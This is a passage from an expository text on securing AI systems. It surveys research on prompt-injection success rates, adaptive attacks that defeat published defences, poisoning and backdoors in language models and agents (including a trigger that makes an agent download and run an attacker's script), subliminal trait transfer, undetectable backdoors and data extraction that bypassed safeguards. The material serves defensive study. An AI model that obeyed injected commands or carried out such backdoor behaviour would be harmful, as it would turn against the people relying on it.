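An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the benefits-office agent follows a hidden command 0.1% of the time, and 100 letters a month contain one, the office has about a 10% chance of at least one successful attack in a month and about 70% in a year.

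Attackers' measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200, where independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

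This is probably because each single-attempt figure averages scenarios of very different difficulty. Attackers soon succeed in the easy ones, and further attempts at the hard ones achieve little. The formula therefore exaggerates what someone gains by repeating an attack on one well-protected target. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one.

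### Why defences fail after publication

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks. The defence may stop everything on the list, but an attacker who knows how it works will try something else. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

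Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to write better texts. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and others were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
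|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
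| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

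Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker get past it. MELON, for example, runs the model twice and assumes that an injected command will have the same effect both times, so an attacker who has read the MELON paper can write a command that takes effect only in the first run.

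These attackers had advantages a dishonest claimant would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design, as is usual in computer security. That seems right for a product that anyone can buy or download and study. The human participants, however, had less information than the automated attacks and did better. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

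Newer tests by developers include adaptive attackers. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filters on |
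|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. The absolute rates therefore don't predict what would happen in an office. But Claude Opus 5 went from second best to worst when the attacker improved, so a model's good result against one attacker is poor evidence that it will resist another.

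In the stronger test, every successful attack on Claude Fable 5.1 occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responded in its place. Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse redirects suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and it redirected about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been easier, since the filter had let them through, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the rest. The result still suggests that a safeguard against one danger can expose a system to another, which testers would miss if they examined only the newest model.

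### Training language models against an attacker

Developers now use adversarial training on language models too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to write prompt injections alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also hijacked a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

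OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterwards, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker is the user, succeeded against it. This is a large improvement, but the same model had a 27.0% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan hides its attacks in documents and allows 15 attempts. Still, they fit the pattern from image classifiers, in which training protects best against the attacks it included.

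Unlike the image classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol apparently performed no worse in ordinary use after adversarial training. OpenAI found no effect on its normal capabilities and tested separately for refusals of legitimate requests. If other models show the same result, adversarial training offers a much better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance for the benefits-office agent than for the obstacle detector.

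Collecting more attacks is not enough to defend a system. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of small variations on one attack.

Willison (2026) accepts that developers have made prompt injection much harder by training models to resist it, and discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.05% on the success rate of similar attempts, but this bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers. Willison still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

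### Classifiers around the model

A classifier can check text before the model acts on it, or check each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic combines both in what it calls auto mode. In its test of browser agents, which covered 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.6% of hijacking attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards and none did with them. In an earlier test, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

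The browser test of Fable 5.1, however, used a fixed set of attacks that Anthropic had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. In the coding test with the stronger adaptive attacker, filters on incoming text cut the attack success rate to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the two layers independently. But both could fail for the same reason, for example because a command looks like normal office procedure. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

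Classifiers also flag legitimate inputs. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 letters a month, ten of which contain hidden commands, and a classifier catches 90% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the other letters. Staff would have to read about 109 flagged letters to find nine attacks. An office could probably manage that, though the tenth attack would still reach the agent. Making the classifier stricter would catch more attacks but delay more valid claims, including letters that contain legitimate requests for action.

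### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and design the agent so that those attacks can do little harm. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this because the same attacks worked across many models. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

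CaMeL uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted documents, and writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task. The second reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs, but it cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against rules before carrying it out. A command in a document therefore cannot add a step to the program, although it can still corrupt an extracted value.

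This comes much closer to the protection that databases have, because it doesn't rely on a model detecting an attack. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users may stop reading approval requests carefully if they get too many.

Another problem for the benefits office is that its agent can't plan its work before reading the letter. The office could get around this by writing a fixed procedure for each common kind of request. A model with no tools would read the letter and choose a procedure from the list, and ordinary software would carry it out. For a change of address, the software would extract the new address, check that it exists, and write to the old one to confirm the change. A malicious letter could still trigger the wrong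 procedure, but only one that the office had approved. Letters that fit no procedure would go to an officer, so the agent would handle fewer letters by itself.

Restricting the steps an agent can take doesn't protect the judgments made along the way. If the procedure uses a model to judge whether a claimant's illness meets the rules for a disability payment, the answer has to depend on what the claimant's letter says. A command hidden in the letter could change that answer from no to yes without adding a step or breaking a rule about where data may go. For decisions like this, an officer would have to read the letter itself, since the agent's summary could contain the same error.

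## Guarding against a system that has learned the wrong thing

A network can learn the wrong thing even if nobody tampers with its inputs, as the bear classifier did when it relied on snow. Suppose the obstacle detector's developers photographed most of their obstacles on a concrete test track and most of their empty roads on public asphalt. A network that reports an obstacle whenever it sees concrete would get most of these images right. The link between concrete and obstacles is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but not on the road. Test images from the same collection contain the same correlation, so the network would pass its test and then miss a fallen ladder on asphalt.

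Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the effect in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network ranked a random case of pneumonia above a random healthy case 93% of the time. At a third hospital system this fell to about 82%. The researchers also trained networks that recognised where an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 86% on the same measure. The network clearly could have used the hospital as a shortcut, though different equipment or patients may explain part of the drop.

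If engineers anticipate a correlation, they can collect data that breaks it, such as photographs of the empty test track and of ladders on asphalt. The National Academies committee lists two options for correlations that nobody anticipates. One is to use methods that learn only causal relationships, but these often need controlled experiments that may be impractical in safety-critical work. The other is to use tools that highlight the parts of an image that led to an answer, but someone has to look at the results case by case.

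### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent can make a similar mistake about its goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended goal in new conditions. *AI Forge*, a guide to research challenges from DARPA, the US defence research agency, distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is wrong.

The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a report named after the game, found that an agent trained this way collected the coin in 59.13%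 of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varied training helps a system learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But the designers had to think of moving the coin. Suppose every claim in the benefits-office agent's training ended with a decision letter. The agent might learn to get a letter sent, and nobody would notice until a new law required the office to hold some claims open.

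### Planting a false correlation on purpose

An attacker who can add to the training data can create a correlation that suits them. The damage from ordinary data poisoning may show up in everyday use, but a backdoor is a false correlation with a trigger that almost never appears there, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. For the obstacle detector, the trigger could be a yellow sticker that appears in the training images only on unlabelled barriers.

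Getting such data into a training set can be cheap. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and put different images there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, for about $60.

Researchers studying language models had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and the rest on about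 10 or 40. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to learn a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger and writing normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

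The result does not show that 250 documents are enough to make a model do something dangerous. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and they note that more complex behaviour may need more documents. Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. However, the team also used fine-tuning, the shorter training on chosen examples that follows pretraining, to teach a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

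### Backdoors and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous backdoor planted during pretraining could persist in a working agent. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's machines. It was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. Many of the poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes that included the command for this as an installation step.

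The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. If the command appeared in only 8% of attempts, the result would still be about 93%, but an attacker gets many attempts at an agent in daily use. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, so a capability test would not have exposed the backdoor.

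The attack used 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. It still sometimes worked with about 500,000, close to the number in those documents.

Later training removes some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time, but subsequent training on clean human preference data deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. A likely reason is that preference training directly discourages harmful answers but does not train a model to ignore a strange installation step.

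Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server. After this fine-tuning, the models contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then used clean tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Because the server returned correct answers, asking it earned more reward than working alone, and the models ended up contacting it in 40% to 98% of cases on the training tasks.

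The server could also teach the model other things. When the server added an advertisement to its answers, one model's recommendations of a certain brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68% on questions outside the training set. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still sent its questions to the server. The attack needs a training environment with internet access, so a developer can prevent this version by blocking unapproved connections. It also failed when too few of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

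### Traits in data that a model wrote

Developers often train one model on text written by another, which gives the model a less obvious way to learn the wrong thing. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This is called subliminal learning, and its cause is still unclear. In these experiments, it worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

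More complicated traits can also pass through numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student was trained only on numbers, yet it answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of those with male names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

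It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on, and it usually faded if the instructions at the start of the prompt changed. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA.

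*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is harder to dismiss because its attack works between unrelated models. The researchers told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Student models from other companies still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. But the main experiments used entirely poisoned data sets, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the 250-document experiment. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of a developer's fine-tuning data.

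### Screening the data and inspecting the model

A developer can discard a lot of suspicious text with little loss. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents in a training set of 260 million. Deleting those 260,000 documents would hardly matter. If the filter also caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents, the remaining 100 would be too few for the gibberish attack. The attacker can respond by planting more documents or by writing ones that the filter misses, such as the technical notes in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

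Screening fails more completely when no single example looks wrong. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of their data-poisoning attack and asked it to remove the poisoned examples. They also had another model reword every answer. Neither defence consistently stopped the attack, nor did any of the nine others they tried.

Records of where data came from help developers detect tampering. If the publisher of an image collection stores a digital fingerprint of each image, developers can reject any that have changed since. DARPA wants such records to cover a system's whole history, including data and code written by AI. A signed record shows that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, but the file may have been poisoned before then.

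After training, a defender can search for the trigger with software that, much like an adversarial attack, looks for a small patch or short text that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong output. This suits an image classifier because it has a short list of possible outputs. With a language model, the defender may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour to look for, and a trigger such as an ordinary file path gives little reason for suspicion.

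Defenders can also question the model or examine its internal workings, as detectors from the US government's TrojAI programme do. Audits sometimes caught *Phantom Transfer*, but less often when a password activated the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduced SALVE, which works from the data instead. It searches for a readable prompt that would account for the data set, and it reliably identified the teacher's trait in the standard subliminal-learning setting.

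Reviewing training data works much better when the reviewer knows what to look for. When Lai and colleagues had a language model review a sample of training records for anything suspicious, only one of its 22 flags was a real call to the attacker's server. They expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would have caught the calls to that server.

### Limiting each example's influence by voting

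A developer can guard against poisoned training data without having to recognise it by limiting the influence of each example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into slices, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose there are 100 models, and 70 vote "obstacle" while 30 vote "clear". A fixed rule assigns each example to one slice according to its content, so a poisoned example can affect only one model. At worst it turns one "obstacle" vote into a "clear" vote, which narrows the lead of 40 by two. After 19 poisoned examples the vote is at least 51 to 49, and the answer stands. A twentieth could produce a tie. In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the answer survives any number of added or deleted examples *m* for which

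*a − b > 2m.*

Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one addition, which may fall in different slices, so the same vote withstands only nine replacements.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker designs the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

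Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on so little of it. In the earlier example, a detector trained on 100,000 images missed 4% of cyclists at dusk, and each tenfold cut in data doubled the misses. With 100 slices of 1,000 images, each model would miss 16%. Voting corrects some of these errors, but not those that most of the models share.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even with more than 500 images added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they could guarantee the same share against only nine added images. Their CIFAR-10 system, a vote among 50 models, labelled about 70% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%.

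*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible from their data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

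Voting does not scale to large language models. A model trained on 1% of the usual text would be much less capable, and the developer would have to run 100 of them to answer each question. The models would also write 100 different letters to a claimant, so no letter would have a majority. Even a unanimous vote of 100 withstands only 49 poisoned documents, so a guarantee against 250 would need more than 500 models.

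The guarantee is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that one bad example can corrupt a model. If 250 documents are spread over 100 slices, each model trains on only two or three of them, probably too few to corrupt it. Voting might therefore stop such an attack in practice, even though nobody could prove in advance that it would.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who supplies a finished model has more power than someone who poisons its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a supplier can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test.

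Suppose honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest supplier produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. With the key, the supplier can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *g(x′) = −g(x)*. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector *D*,

*|Pr[D(h) = "backdoor"] − Pr[D(g) = "backdoor"]| is negligible.*

A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. The paper proves two results from different premises.

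| Premise | If the detector can only query the model | If the detector can read every weight |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier controls | The finished model | The random numbers in the training procedure |
| Which models the result covers | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed |
| What has to be hard to compute | Forging a digital signature | Certain lattice problems or, for ReLU networks, the planted clique problem |
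| What limits the detector | Efficient computation and query access | Efficient computation |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For the result about queries, the supplier adds a component to the network that checks whether some inconspicuous digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and overrides the network's answer if they do. A tester who cannot forge signatures will never find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added component, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

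In the result about weights, the supplier picks first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input exploits the pattern and reverses the model's answer. The supplier can do the rest of the training honestly, using the client's own data. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can distinguish these weights from random ones.

This second result does not cover the networks developers normally use, because those have a trained first layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend it to some deep networks, proving that the backdoor is undetectable even with unlimited computing power. Their networks still need a fixed random first layer, and the backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs alike instead of reversing an answer. They also point out that, in the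 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can find inputs that fool the network even better than the backdoor does. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors for modern image classifiers and conjectures, but does not prove, that they are undetectable.

People who can only poison data probably can't achieve this kind of secrecy. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may not exist until someone has used the backdoor. The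 proof also doesn't cover attacks that rely on an outside server, as Lai and colleagues' did.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The benefits office may not need to know whether a backdoor exists if it can make one useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Suppose the office buys a network that calculates payments, and the correct payment *f(x)* is a weighted sum of the figures *x* in a claim. The supplier has arranged for one person's claim to get the wrong answer. Instead of asking about *x* directly, the office picks random figures *r* and uses the fact that

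*f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).*

The office queries the network on *x + r* and on *r*, then subtracts the second answer from the first. The method chooses the random figures *r* so that each query alone looks like an ordinary claim. If the network is wrong on 1% of ordinary claims, at most 2% of these pairs contain a wrong answer. The office repeats this with 15 different values of *r* and takes the median, which has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong because of wrong answers. The network may still be wrong about *x* itself, but that doesn't affect the result because the office never queries it on *x*.

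This protection depends on the form of the correct answer and assumes nothing about how the supplier built the network. The proofs cover answers that are close to weighted sums, polynomials, or certain yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Whether an image contains a pedestrian has no known form of this kind, so the proofs do not cover the obstacle detector.

For images, the 2022 paper suggests a form of randomised smoothing, which disables any backdoor whose trigger is small compared with the added noise. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the classifier less accurate. The client could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. That would defeat the attack on first-layer weights, but only for a client who knows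 how to specify the training and needs the supplier only for computing power.

### Systems that keep learning in use

Some systems keep learning after they enter service. The vehicle's maker might retrain the obstacle detector each week on footage from its customers, or the benefits office might adjust its agent whenever a claimant wins an appeal. NIST warns that attackers can corrupt data during this period as well as during the original training. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote its guidance, says that a few dozen training examples can be enough for a poisoning attack.

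The people who use the system or are affected by it then supply its training data. A group of dishonest claimants could submit similar appeals until the agent learned to accept a certain kind of false document. The office could cap how much any one person's cases count in an update, although that won't stop someone with many false identities. It could also let officers check the appeals before the agent learns from them, but this would slow the agent's learning.

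Every update also produces a system that nobody has tested. DARPA suggests comparing the behaviour of successive versions. That catches sudden changes, but an attacker can avoid detection by making gradual ones. If the office accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points, 52 weekly updates could lower it by 5 points without failing a check. The office should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

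It should also keep the old versions and the data behind each update, so that it can undo the damage. Someone first has to work out which update introduced the poisoned data, and a backdoor may have been dormant for months before its first use.

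## Preventing a system from revealing the wrong thing

When the benefits office retrains its agent on claimants' appeals, anyone who can question the agent may be able to obtain those claimants' private details. AI systems can also leak information that isn't in their training data.

| What leaks | How | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Membership inference | Someone learns that the office used a neighbour's file to train a fraud detector |
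| The content of the training data | Model inversion or extraction | The agent reproduces a claimant's letter |
| The model itself | Copying through its outputs, or theft of its parameters | A rival builds a cheap imitation of the agent |
| Documents the system reads while working | Disclosure in a reply or action | The agent gives a man his former wife's new address |

### Detecting that a record was used

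Revealing that a person's record was in the training data can be harmful by itself. If an office trained its fraud detector only on people it had investigated, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour was investigated.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the model usually fits them slightly better than similar examples it has never seen. The gap is largest for unusual records and for models that overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of those examples instead of general patterns. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain described this weakness in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019).

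Any language model can predict "Thank you for your letter", so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Attackers therefore compare the target with reference models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text suggests memorisation when it is likely under the target but not under the reference models. In LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without. Suppose a letter has a loss of about 2.0 in the models trained on it and about 2.4 in the others. If its loss in the target is 2.05, the target was probably trained on it.

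When researchers randomly split examples into those used to train a large language model and those left out, simpler attacks often barely beat guessing at telling the two apart. Several studies reported AUROC scores of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5, but their left-out examples came from after the model's training cutoff. An attack could do well on such a test just by noticing dates, since a letter about a benefit introduced in 2026 can't have been in a 2025 training set.

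This left open whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and running LiRA with randomly split data. When the target was trained on each example once, as is common in large training runs, the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

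Membership inference therefore works on language models, but only modestly under typical pretraining conditions. This is little reassurance for the office, because fine-tuning an agent on a few thousand letters usually means training on each letter several times. Even with an average score near 0.55, an attacker could also identify a few people's records with confidence.

### Getting the data back out

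*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

Language models memorise some of their training data because of the way developers train them. General patterns of English help a model predict most of a claimant's letter but not her phone number, so the model can lower its loss on those digits only by storing them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could then store about 450 megabytes, while large training sets run to tens of terabytes. A novel that appears in the data many times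 is much more likely to be stored than a letter that appears once.

Attackers can also recover information from image classifiers. In model inversion, they start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the network's confidence in one label, much as in an adversarial attack. In a face-recognition system, where each label is one person, the result may be a recognisable face. The obstacle detector's "pedestrian" label covers many people, so inversion would more likely produce a vague human shape.

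The standard test for extraction gives a language model 50 tokens of training text, about 37 words, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Chatbots seldom continue text this way, so in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models differently in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

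| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. Still, the safeguards on these commercial systems didn't always prevent extraction.

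Fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards, though researchers disagree about how much text it causes models to reveal. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three leading models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper considers this measurement invalid because it counts matches of only five words and pools them over 100 attempts at each passage, and because the summaries may contain some of the books' wording.

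Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the first objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and fewer than 6% were in runs of 50 or more. The objection about the summaries looks weaker, because GPT-4o scored only about 7% on the same kind of prompt before fine-tuning. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine, and they cover much of a few books. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 or more words covered 69% of *Coraline*. So fine-tuning brings out text that a model would otherwise withhold, but for most books it brings out far less than the headline figure suggests.

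None of these experiments shows how often a private letter would leak, because bestsellers are widely copied online and private letters are not. The office needs a guarantee that also covers rare records.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

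*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,*

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the main limit fails.

If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was used by at most exp(ε). An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a confidence of at most

*exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)).*

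For ε = 1 this is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The last column below applies the same limit to an attacker who initially puts the chance at one in a thousand.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
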